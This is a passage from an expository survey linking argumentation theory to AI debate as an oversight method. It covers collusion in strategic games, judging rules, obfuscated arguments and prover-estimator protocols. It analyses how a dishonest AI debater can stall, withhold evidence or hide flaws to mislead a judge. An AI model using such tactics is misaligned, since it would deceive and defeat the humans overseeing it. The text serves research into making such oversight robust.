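Smaller explanations are harder to check. Ulbricht and Wallner show that deciding whether a set is a strong explanation is coNP-complete under grounded semantics and Π2-complete under complete, preferred and stable semantics. They also point out that this is a case of necessary credulous acceptance in an incomplete framework where the set's members are definite and all other arguments are uncertain. The guarantee therefore covers only listed arguments. Their *Strongly Accepting Subframeworks* extends the approach towards arguments built from premises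 and rules.

### Players with private arguments

In the games above, the rules refer to a graph that already exists. In a court case or a negotiation, each side knows its own arguments and decides which ones to disclose. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete*, study a dialogue game of this kind in which the players put forward rules. Maher (2016), in *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation*, carries the idea over to abstract graphs:

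1. Some arguments may be common knowledge at the start. Each player also has a private set that the other player can't see.
2. The players take turns, beginning with the proponent. On each turn, a player adds one or more private arguments to the common graph, and nobody can withdraw an argument.
3. After the proponent's turn, the claim must be accepted on the common graph. After the opponent's turn, it must not be.
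4. A player who can't achieve this loses.

To choose a move, a player has to find a set of private arguments that gives the desired verdict when added to the common graph. Adding all the player's private arguments may not work, because they can attack each other. Governatori and colleagues prove that choosing a move is NP-complete in their game, and Maher proves the same for both players on abstract graphs under grounded semantics. As with choosing a completion, the difficulty is in finding a set that works, since any one candidate is easy to check.

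Players may need to add several arguments in one turn. Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, gives an example in which the opponent has two objections and the proponent has two replies to each. After the proponent has used one reply to each objection, the opponent adds one argument that defeats both replies. Both objections are in force again, and the proponent can restore the claim only by adding the two remaining replies in the same turn. If players could add only one argument per turn, the proponent would lose, even though the claim is accepted on the whole graph.

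Even when players can state several arguments per turn, the side that the whole graph favours may lose. Maher's second example adds one argument to the structure of the patch dispute. The proponent privately holds C and A. The opponent holds B, D and M, "This release never runs in batch mode", which attacks D. Only the opponent knows M, and the rules allow an opponent who wants to win to withhold it. The players state C, B, A and D in turn, and the proponent has no answer to D. On the graph of all five arguments, however, M defeats D, so A defeats B and C is accepted.

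### Collusion and espionage

Maher uses this example to show how two players can fix the result. Suppose the opponent has secretly agreed to lose and answers C with B and M together. The proponent replies with A. M is now on the common graph, so stating D no longer helps, and the opponent has no effective move left and loses in what looks like an ordinary game. In this case the fixed result matches the verdict of the whole graph, but only because the players' agreement happened to put M on the common graph.

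A careful observer would ask why the opponent stated M when B was enough. In 2020 Maher therefore proposed allowing only minimal moves. A move is minimal if it gives the player the desired verdict and no smaller part of it would. Maher proves that a minimal move is always at least as good for the player as the same move with unnecessary arguments added, because the player can hold the extra arguments back and use them later. The standard therefore does not disadvantage an honest player. Requiring the move with the fewest arguments would be too strict, because one argument may achieve the same verdict as two others, but the other side may be able to answer that one and not the pair.

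Maher also analyzes how hard it is to compute a way to profit from two kinds of corruption. In collusion, the players must find a sequence of legal moves that ends with the agreed winner. In espionage, one player secretly learns the other's arguments and looks for a strategy that wins against every reply. The espionage problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the input's size, with no limit on time. PSPACE contains every level of the polynomial hierarchy.

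| Task | Grounded semantics | Stable semantics, where the proponent wants the claim in every extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose the proponent's move | NP-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Choose the opponent's move | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Collude | Σ2-complete | Σ2-complete |
| Collude when both players must make minimal moves | Σ2-complete | Σ3-complete |
| Use espionage to win | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

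Maher calls a game resistant to a form of corruption if exploiting that corruption is harder than playing honestly, assuming that the levels of the polynomial hierarchy differ. Under grounded semantics, the game is resistant to both forms. Under stable semantics, the original rules don't protect against collusion when the proponent wants the claim in every extension, because colluding to arrange the result is no harder than choosing the proponent's next move. Requiring minimal moves restores resistance.

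This is weak protection in practice. The results describe the worst case as graphs grow, and two people could work out a plan for the patch example in a minute. Programs also solve many Σ2-complete problems of moderate size, as the experiments on enforcement showed.

Maher argues that no standard of play can expose all collusion without also restricting honest players. To see why in the patch dispute, suppose the opponent holds B and E, and the proponent holds C, G, K and the strict-mode argument S, which attacks both B and K. After the opponent states B, the proponent can answer with G or S, and each is a minimal move.

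- If the proponent chooses G, the opponent states E, the proponent answers with K, and C is accepted.
- If the proponent chooses S, the opponent again states E. But S defeats K, since strict mode skips backups, so the proponent has no answer to E and loses.

A proponent who has agreed to lose will choose S. An honest one might also choose S, because nobody has mentioned saved settings yet, so a record of the moves can't show whether the proponent agreed to lose. The choice also determines whether the result matches that of the whole graph, where S is in, K is out and C is rejected. If the proponent chooses G, C is accepted even though the proponent's own hidden argument, S, would defeat it.

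### Prakken's relevance rule

Rules can also limit which arguments players may add at a given moment. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) studies dialogues in which every move either attacks or concedes an earlier move by the other side. Moves are in or out under the same conditions as arguments. Asking for reasons counts as an attack until the other player gives some. Under the strict relevance rule, each attack must change the current status of the first claim. Relevance here depends on the dialogue as it stands, whereas the relevance of an uncertain element depends on how the graph might be completed.

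In Prakken's example, Paul says his car is very safe, and Olga asks why. Paul says it has an airbag. Olga objects that newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause, and Paul replies that newspapers are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then objects that the car's maximum speed is very high. Paul's claim is in at the start, and each later move changes its status, so all of them are relevant. Olga could not have raised the car's speed together with the newspaper reports, because the reports had already put the claim out.

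The rule stops players from adding objections while they are winning, and from winning arguments that don't affect the outcome. If the proponent of the patch has answered B with both A and G, the opponent may not state D, because G keeps B out anyway. The opponent has to attack G or find another objection to C. The opponent in Maher's example couldn't state M alongside B either, since M has no effect on the status of C at that point. But the rule doesn't make the opponent state M later, when it would help the other side.

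Players must be able to return to earlier moves for the rule to work well. Olga does this when she brings up the car's speed, which is an objection to Paul's original claim, not his last statement. A stricter protocol would make each player answer the previous move. Prakken suggests this may suit settings with little time, but new information can make it unreliable.

Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, defines two tests for disputes in which new information can arrive during the dispute. A protocol is sound if the proponent wins only when the claim is acceptable given what the players have said. It is fair if, whenever the claim becomes acceptable in this sense, the proponent can win every continuation that brings in no new information. The opponent has a corresponding guarantee. Prakken finds that some protocols that work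 with fixed information fail these tests when information can change.

For example, when the proponent answers the crash report with "The release has no input module", that premise also supports a new objection to C. If the opponent may attack only the last statement, they can no longer raise this objection, and the proponent wins even though C is not acceptable given what the players have said.

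Soundness and fairness concern only the information that the players have stated. Prakken notes that some civil procedures treat arguments neither party has stated as legally irrelevant, so the verdict in those cases is supposed to reflect only what was stated. If a judge instead wants to know whether the claim is true, a sound and fair protocol does not account for information the players have kept to themselves.

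The relevance rule doesn't keep dialogues short. On the tree with 1,093 arguments, suppose the proponent keeps to one winning strategy and answers every attack immediately. The opponent can raise all 39 attacks in the strategy one by one, and each changes the claim's status to out until the proponent answers it. The dialogue takes 79 moves, and the claim's status changes 78 times. At every stage, the status favours whoever moved last, so if time runs out after one of the opponent's moves, the claim is rejected even though the proponent has a reply.

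## AI debates that stop before the graph is explored

When a debate about the patch ends after A, the judge accepts C without having read D. A judge who knows that debates can end too early needs a rule for handling unstated arguments.

An incomplete framework can describe the judge's position by treating the arguments and attacks in the transcript as definite and the replies a debater could still have made as uncertain. If D is the only such reply, C is possibly but not necessarily accepted.

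This model combines research on AI debate and on argumentation frameworks, two fields that have mostly developed separately. The main theorems about AI debate use games and models of computation, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) mentions argumentation frameworks but sets them aside. The model and the three judging rules below are therefore an interpretation, not a published account of debate. The later comparisons with stability, dependencies and argument games are also interpretations.

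### Three judging rules

The simplest rule treats every unstated argument as absent and computes the grounded extension of the revealed part of the graph. When each statement attacks the one before it, as in the patch dispute, the last speaker always wins under this rule.

A stricter judge could require necessary acceptance, where C passes only if it is accepted no matter how the uncertain replies turn out. But the judge seldom has a list of possible replies, and if every statement might have an unstated attacker, no claim passes. The rule works only when the debaters can reach statements that the judge can check directly, such as the line of code that rejects empty input. Even then, the proponent has to show a full winning strategy, with an answer to every possible reply, rather than win a single sequence of moves.

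If the opponent was able to refute an argument and had a reason to, but didn't, a judge can also take that as evidence that no refutation exists.

### How much silence proves

Suppose the proponent states an argument and the opponent does not refute it. Let p be the probability, before the silence, that a successful attack on the argument exists, meaning one that the proponent could not answer. Let q be the probability that the opponent would find and state such an attack if it existed. There are two ways to get silence:

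- A successful attack exists, but the opponent doesn't state it. This has probability p(1 − q).
- No successful attack exists. This has probability 1 − p.

Together these have probability 1 − pq. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a successful attack exists given silence is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). Here are the results for p = 0.5.

| q | Probability that a successful attack still exists |
| --- | --- |
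| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

If a successful attack exists and the opponent would raise it with probability q, the opponent's silence multiplies the odds that such an attack exists by 1 − q. Silence is therefore stronger evidence when the opponent would have spoken up more reliably. The calculation also assumes the judge can recognize an unsuccessful attack. Otherwise, an opponent with no good objection could avoid silence by making a bad one.

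An opponent has a reason to state a successful attack if they want to win, but not if they have agreed to lose. Even an opponent who wants to win may fail to find one. If the turn limit prevents the opponent from replying, q is 0 and the lack of a reply is not evidence about whether a successful attack exists. This happens when the patch debate ends after A, so a judge who thought there was an even chance of a successful attack on A should still think so.

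Small doubts add up when a claim depends on many arguments. In the tree with 1,093 arguments, the proponent's winning strategy uses 40. Suppose p = 0.5 and q = 0.9 for each, independently. After silence, each has a 91 percent chance of being safe from attack, but the chance that all 40 are safe is only about 2 percent. For the judge to be 99 percent sure of the whole strategy, q would have to be about 0.99975.

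Irving and colleagues use the same idea informally in a game where two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can win by revealing it, so Irving and colleagues treat his decision not to reveal it as an admission that Alice is telling the truth. In this game q is close to 1, because Bob sees the whole image and one pixel is enough to refute the lie.

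### Why one line of argument might be enough

Irving and colleagues expect that if both debaters play optimally, one line of argument will give the same verdict as the whole tree, as it does in the grounded game. This is because a debater who knows the whole tree will choose the branch on which the other side has no good answer. They compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which opening move was best.

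Their example of counting primes shows how much a single path can cover. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2^64. Testing every number would take about 1.8 × 10^19 tests, but a debate can proceed as follows:

1. Alice states how many primes are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total.
2. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong.
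3. They repeat this with the chosen half. After 64 rounds a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two counts is wrong in every round, so Bob can trace the error down to a single number. He can't do this if all her counts are right.

Irving and colleagues prove that optimal debate can answer any question in PSPACE, even if the judge can only run polynomial-time checks and the number of statements is polynomial in the length of the question. A judge who checks one proposed solution can handle only questions in NP. Each extra statement adds a quantifier, since one debater needs a statement that works for every reply the other could make.

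The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the error, and finding out may be as hard as counting the primes himself. Irving and colleagues also list several practical conditions:

- The debaters must be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute.
- The judge must understand the final statement and count one refuted point as a defeat, even if the same debater made other points that were more convincing.
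- Debaters who play almost optimally must be almost honest, which the theorem does not show.
- Training must be stable. Two systems could both become honest, forget how to point out lies because there are none, and then lose to a version that starts lying again.

The last condition also affects inference from silence. If debaters get little practice at refuting lies, q falls, so silence is weak evidence by the time one of them starts to lie.

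Irving and colleagues regard a debate as a failure if the judge is still changing sides at the end. Researchers can test for this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

A debate that is too short need not end in a wrong answer, because a debater can argue that the question cannot be settled within the limit. Suppose the question is who wins a long game, and the debate allows 100 moves. Alice claims that 100 moves are too few to decide the game. She then plays to delay the result, and Bob plays to win quickly. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim. If not, the judge learns that the answer depends on longer lines of play. This is similar to showing that a verdict is not yet stable. The judge must reward such claims only when the debater can defend them, because otherwise debaters could say that no question can be settled within the limit.

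### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey study a simplified debate in which they can calculate how far the result is from the truth. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of a function f of these features, which is also between 0 and 1. The debate has four steps:

1. Both debaters see the whole world, and each gives an answer.
2. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature. Chance decides who goes first.
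3. The judge knows how probable each possible world was in advance, and calculates the expected value of f given the 2N revealed features.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to this value wins. Each debater's payoff is the other's distance from the value minus their own.

A debate's error is the distance between the winning answer and the true value of f. Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters don't lie about features, because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check that feature. The judge ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing which features to reveal, and so infers nothing from the features they leave out.

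If f depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough, because an honest debater can reveal all the features without help. If f depends on N + 1 features, the worst-case error can be 1, the largest possible, and for some questions the average error is 1/2.

A question can put the honest debater at a disadvantage. Suppose the answer is 1 only if K features all equal 1, and they all do. The honest debater has to reveal all K, while the dishonest one reveals irrelevant features. If each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the honest debater runs out of turns with ten of the K features still hidden, the judge's estimate of the answer is 1/2^10, or about 0.1 percent. If the features can take any value from 0 to 1, a value of exactly 1 has probability zero, so the estimate stays at 0 until the judge has seen all K features. The honest debater has the same burden as the proponent in an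 argument game, who must answer every attack.

Debates can also be unstable. Suppose the answer is the exclusive-or of the K features, which is 1 if an odd number of them equal 1, and 0 otherwise. If each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the estimate stays at 1/2 until all K features are known, because the last one decides the answer. The dishonest debater won't reveal any of them, so the honest one needs K turns.

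If a value of 1 is rare, the judge instead changes sides with each new statement, as in the patch dispute. Suppose there are ten features that each equal 1 with a probability of 1 percent. The judge starts with a 9 percent belief that the answer is 1. If all ten features equal 1, this belief rises to 92 percent after a debater reveals the first, falls to 7 percent after the second and rises to 93 percent after the third. The judge is confident each time because another 1 seems unlikely.

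A dishonest debater can also stall. Kovařík and Carey add to the question an unlikely problem that would make the answer 0 and an equally unlikely fix that cancels it. The world contains both, but neither affects the estimate until someone reveals the problem. The estimate then drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. An honest debater who has ten turns and needs eight for the main case can answer two such problems but not three. If each fix consists of several features, answering a single problem takes several turns.

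### The last word and early stopping

The debater who speaks second has an advantage in feature debate. The judge's final estimate is lowest when the debater arguing for a low value speaks second, and highest when the debater arguing for a high value does. Kovařík and Carey show that the optimal answers are exactly those between these two estimates, so at least one optimal answer must be wrong by at least half the gap between the estimates.

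They suggest comparing the results of the debate in both orders, a test that doesn't require knowing the true answer. If the results differ a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth, but a small difference doesn't show that it is close. In the example where all K features must equal 1, the estimate can be 0 in both orders when the true answer is 1.

Feature debate works better when each feature is independent evidence about a yes-or-no question, such as the replies of unrelated survey respondents. We can then write the judge's belief as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so the order of speaking doesn't matter. Each debater reveals the strongest evidence for their side, and the error in the final log-odds is the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides have not revealed.

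If both debaters present their evidence from strongest to weakest, the judge can stop early. Suppose the losing debater has to move the log-odds by 3 to win and has five turns left, and their last piece of evidence had strength 0.5. Each remaining turn can move the log-odds by at most 0.5, for a total of 2.5, so that debater can no longer win.

The judge can also put an upper limit on how much unrevealed evidence could matter. If 30 features matter, the debaters have revealed 20, and each side's last piece of evidence had strength 0.1, the other ten features can shift the log-odds by at most 1. If the judge's final belief is 90 percent, a belief based on all 30 features would be between 77 and 96 percent.

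Kovařík and Carey also give a bound for questions in which later features matter less. Suppose each statement reveals one binary digit of a feature, and feature i can change f by at most 1/2^i. The error after N rounds is then at most 1/2^k, where k is the square root of N, rounded down. After 16 rounds it is at most 1/16.

In both cases the judge can stop early because the effect of the remaining evidence has a known limit. Argument graphs usually have no such limit. One late argument can reverse the verdict even if the statements just before it changed nothing.

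### Are argumentation frameworks relevant to AI debate?

Kovařík and Carey write that the literature on argumentation frameworks "seems less relevant" to their work because it focuses on nonmonotonic reasoning, in which people can retract claims, and takes the language and structure of arguments as given. They want to study how arguments relate to an underlying model of the world.

Their point about nonmonotonic reasoning is weak. A conclusion can fail without anyone retracting a statement, as C does when D is added. The judge's belief in the exclusive-or example is nonmonotonic in the same sense.

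The point about a world model is stronger. An abstract framework doesn't specify whether the patch is safe, so nobody can use it to calculate how often a judge is right. Systems that build arguments from premises and rules partly address this, and *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* allows both the premises and the rules to be uncertain. But someone still has to supply the possible rules and a probability for each possible world.

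Feature debate has the opposite weakness, because the debaters can reveal facts but cannot object that a fact is irrelevant or that an inference is faulty. Kovařík and Carey think that adding high-level claims an opponent can challenge is especially promising. For this they recommend Prakken's work on persuasion dialogues, which includes rules for how a statement changes a speaker's commitments. So they set aside abstract frameworks but not argumentation theory as a whole. A fuller model of debate would need both attacks, to show which replies matter, and a world model, to measure how often the verdict is correct.

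### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting debate, Bob wins only if he can tell which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that debaters often couldn't do this in tests on physics problems with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

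One example uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and so has no prime factors at all. A quick test shows that the number is composite, so both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false. But to find out which, the honest debater would have to factor the number, which is far harder than running the test. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest debater's proof that the test works must be wrong, without naming the step.

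Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. The lack of a reported mistake would then be evidence for the proof but not for the statements about factors. In the silence calculation, q would be high for the proof and low for the statements about factors.

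The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, a debater supports an answer with a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After repeating this step many times, a debater with a wrong answer has many false subclaims to build on, each of which sounds like something an honest debater would say. Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In one, less than half of the tree had about 30 nodes, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest side.

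In an argument graph, an argument is obfuscated if a successful attack on it exists but q is close to 0. The debaters know an OR dependency, meaning that at least one of many possible attacks is present, but they can't tell which. If each of those attacks would defeat the claim, the claim is out in every completion that satisfies the dependency, so someone who knows the dependency can reject the claim without finding the flaw. The judge doesn't know the dependency, and hears one debater say that a flaw exists and the other deny it.

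Checking steps at random helps only if many steps are flawed. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, ten random checks find it about 1 percent of the time. If a quarter of the steps are wrong, ten checks find at least one error 94 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or so robust that it fails only when many steps are wrong. They believe that many important decisions have no justification of either kind. An expert may have good reasons for a belief, based on long experience, but be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check.

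### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by having one debater write out the whole argument. In their simplest protocol, Alice records every step, Bob names a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Bob can find any error by checking the steps one at a time, so he needs no more computing power than it takes to go through the argument.

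For an argument with T steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. It rests on three assumptions:

- The argument has a complete written version of polynomial length that people could verify if they had enough time.
- The debaters can accurately predict how people would judge each step.
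- Human judgement is the standard of correctness. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people judge some questions wrongly.

Another version of the protocol lets people disagree with one another. Suppose Alice leaves a study out of her review of research on caffeine and learning because she predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the protocol calls for polling a sample of people and comparing the result with her estimate.

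Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the theorem for this version also requires that changing the probabilities of individual judgements by at most ε changes the probability of the final result by at most Kε. The number of human judgements grows with K². If K doesn't depend on the length of the argument, neither does the number of judgements, but K can be as large as T, and then the protocol doesn't reduce the judge's work. The constants are also large. With the figures in the published protocol, the judge would need about 20 million samples even for K = 1, so the theorem describes how the number of samples grows rather than how many a practical debate would need.

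People judge debates only during training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose trusting Alice's answer once the system is in use, as long as Bob points out no flaw. This treats Bob's silence as evidence that the answer has no flaw, which works only if training has made Bob good at finding flaws.

The main drawback of this approach is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning can be short while the version people could check is too long for the system to produce. The debaters can then explore only part of the argument, and the obfuscation problem returns.

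### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to exploring a single path, but they don't require Bob to find the flaw. He only has to estimate probabilities:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into m subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
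4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that people can judge directly.

After the opening round, Alice gains points only if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's errors. Before the last round, the protocol measures an error by comparing Bob's earlier probability for a claim with the probability implied by his new estimates for its parts. In the last round, it compares his probability with human judgement.

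Suppose a main claim holds only if all 100 of its subclaims are true, but one is false and neither debater can locate it. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each has a 1 percent chance of being the false one, which implies that the main claim is false. The protocol in effect lets him assert the OR dependency without naming the flaw. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only one percentage point and she gains very little.

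A dishonest Bob could use the same method against a correct argument. If Alice needs 100 true subclaims, he can reject her claim while being almost right about each one. The protocol therefore works for an honest Alice only if her argument is ρ-stable, meaning that if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

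| What the claim requires | ρ |
| --- | --- |
| A majority of 99 studies support it, and 66 do | about 4 |
| A majority of 99 studies support it, and 50 do | 50 |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 99 |

Despite the name, ρ-stability differs from stability in an incomplete framework. With 66 supporting studies, the verdict could still change if enough of them turned out to be flawed, so it is not the same in every completion.

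The main theorem guarantees an honest prover, Alice, a minimum expected score against any Bob on nearly all questions, provided that she usually has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it. For any dishonest strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her average score low, whether or not her argument is stable. Alice may therefore lose with a correct argument that is fragile, but making a false argument fragile gives her no advantage.

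These guarantees have several limits:

- Bob's computing cost includes a factor of 2^(3m). This is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only when each claim has few parts.
- The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him uses the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him in some other way.
- The result concerns average scores over many questions. It gives the debaters an incentive to answer correctly but doesn't guarantee the verdict in any one debate.

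An earlier published version of the theorem defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main proof. The July 2026 version uses the separate probability of error for each subclaim, as above.

### Protocols from 2026

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little of a transcript a judge needs to read. If Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation made of simple logical operations, and Bob points to one faulty step, the judge reads only Bob's pointer, the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, this comes to 23 bits. The calculation assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't cover the case where Bob can't find the faulty step.

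*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) notes the obfuscated arguments problem and studies protocols with only one prover. Li and colleagues describe single-prover protocols by Chen and co-authors. These protocols work if errors in a small fraction of the human judgements can't change the result, or if the judgements have a certain algebraic structure. They also require everyone to agree on the entire computation in advance, whereas debaters can divide up a claim as they go.

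Li and colleagues keep two debaters but replace Bob's probability estimates with random checks. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates ρ for her argument, and she loses if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her claim but fewer than half do, at least 17 of the 66 don't support it, so a random pick among the 66 finds a false subclaim with a probability of at least 17/66, or just over 1/4.

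Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d over d levels, even if he doesn't know where the flaw is. For ρ = 4 and six levels, this is 1 in 4,096, so about 19,000 repetitions would catch a false claim with 99 percent probability. The whole tree, with 99 subclaims at each step, has about 940 billion end points. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and following the protocol honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. An honest Alice must still be able to answer every subclaim and keep ρ below the limit.

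If Bob follows the protocol, it gives the judge a calculated minimum for q. But a single debate in which Bob finds nothing is weak evidence, since with these numbers it may reduce the odds that the claim is false by only 1 part in 4,096.

Li and colleagues also prove that this number of questions is close to the minimum. If a protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions, the number it needs grows at least in proportion to ρ^d. For a proof in which all 99 steps at each level must be correct, ρ is 99, so random checks take no less work than searching the whole tree.

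## Experiments on judges who see part of an argument

The theorems about AI debate assume a judge who responds to the revealed arguments in a fixed way. Experiments with people and language models test how real judges respond. Some hide relevant material from the judge, while others only approximate this.

### Confidence after an objection and a reply

Under the labelling rules, C is in when it stands alone, and in again once A has defeated B. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested whether people's confidence recovers in the same way. They gave 20 people in Dubai six short disputes, each with a claim, an objection and a reply. In one, the claim is that Alex's car will halt because its battery isn't working, the objection is that the car got a new battery today, and the reply is that the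 garage was closed today. After each statement, participants rated the original conclusion from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true).

The average rating was 5.9 for the claim alone, 4.0 after the objection and 5.2 after the reply, so the reply restored a little under two thirds of the lost confidence. This may be because the replies didn't fully defeat the objections. When 18 other people rated the objections, the average fell only from 5.1 to 4.1 after the reply, about the middle of the scale. The labelling rules would label the objection "out", but these people still thought it about as likely to be true as false.

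In a second experiment, Rahwan and colleagues compared a single reply to an objection with two replies that contradict each other. For example, one objection was that Cody flies because he is a bird, and the two replies were that Cody is a rabbit and that Cody is a cat. With two such replies, the original claim is accepted under preferred semantics but undecided under grounded semantics. Confidence in the claim recovered about as well with two conflicting replies as with one, which fits preferred semantics better. But the experiment had only 47 participants, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

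Rahwan and colleagues suggest that hearing one objection makes people think of others that nobody has mentioned. This would be sensible for a judge who knows that some arguments are missing, but later results count against the explanation. In *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen ran three experiments with 130 people each, of whom 103, 96 and 110 finished.

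| How participants saw the arguments | Result |
| --- | --- |
| One at a time | 5.61 for the claim alone, 5.21 after the reply |
| All three at once | 5.12, not significantly different from 5.21 |
| One at a time, after reading general rules that covered all three | higher ratings at both stages, with a similar drop |

People who saw everything at once were not more confident, which is evidence against the idea that the surprise of a new objection caused the lasting loss of confidence. Those who read the general rules first started out more confident, but they should have started out less confident if people lose confidence because they think of possible objections.

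Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that participants may have had a different graph in mind. "The battery works" and "the battery isn't working" contradict each other, so a participant could read the attacks as mutual. The claim would then be only credulously accepted under preferred semantics, so a lower rating would be reasonable. The claim always came first, so its position may also have affected the ratings.

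These experiments reveal a graph step by step, as a debate does, but there is no larger hidden graph with a known verdict. So they measure how the revealed part affects judges' confidence, but can't show whether that confidence is justified.

### Which semantics predicts people's verdicts

In *Reasoning on conflicting information*, Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022) asked 130 young adults to judge each argument and also draw the attacks between arguments, to show how they interpreted them. The attacks they drew matched the predictions of formal theory, including their direction.

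One graph in the experiments has three replies to an objection, and the replies attack one another in a circle. Grounded and preferred semantics leave every argument undecided. A less common rule, CF2 semantics, drops the requirement that accepted arguments defend themselves. It accepts one of the three replies, and any of them defeats the objection, so it always accepts the claim.

Guillaume and colleagues found that some lesser-known semantics predicted people's judgments better than the best-known ones. *An argumentation semantics for rational human evaluation of arguments* describes a similar result from an earlier study by Cramer and Guillaume, in which participants discussed the arguments in groups. CF2 and three other semantics were significantly better predictors in that study. Someone who uses grounded semantics to predict a human judge's verdict may therefore underestimate how readily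 people accept a claim whose defences are disputed.

### Which defences people choose to mention

The speakers' choice of arguments also affects what a judge sees. In *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, Scheffers, Bex and Brinkhuis (2026) told participants to assume that a claim was true and explain it by choosing from a list of arguments. In one example, Jessie saw Stephen at a crime scene. Stephen's father says that Stephen was at dinner, and Stephen says he has never been to the scene. Participants could reply that the father is forgetful, that an old photograph shows Stephen at the scene, or that neither man is a reliable witness. The list also contained an irrelevant fact about Jessie's credit card.

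Of the 15 possible selections, five answer both counterarguments and leave out the irrelevant fact, and only one of those does so with a single argument. Scheffers and colleagues conclude that people's choices largely agree with formal definitions that pick out relevant and sufficient defences.

They also describe an earlier study in which people preferred direct defences of a claim to defences of those defences. A speaker with this preference leaves out the arguments a judge would need if someone attacked a direct defence. The new experiment doesn't test how much this matters, because its graphs contain no attacks on defences.

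### A judge who sees four or six pixels

Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal includes a small experiment that tests partial disclosure directly. Two debaters see an image of a handwritten digit that is hidden from the judge. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing pixels, which they can't lie about, until the judge has seen four or six.

The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from randomly chosen pixels. A search program with full access to the judge chose the debaters' moves, trying 10,000 continuations for each move. The debate results below are the share of images for which the honest debater won, averaged over both speaking orders.

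| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change the answer | Debate, liar commits to an answer first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the second and third columns, because in both the judge has to pick the right digit out of ten. Debate adds 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. The judge's task is easier when the liar must commit, because the judge only has to compare two digits. To model commitment, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if any succeeded. Taking the liar's best result gives the liar an advantage because the search is partly random, so they averaged three games for each lie to reduce it.

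The honest debater won more often with four pixels when the liar had to commit to a digit in advance than with six pixels when the liar did not. A liar who hasn't committed can wait to see which pixels are revealed and then choose the wrong digit that fits them best.

Commitment also reduced the advantage of moving second. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0 percent of the time when moving first and 68.4 percent when moving second. With commitment, the figures were 83.8 and 86.7 percent.

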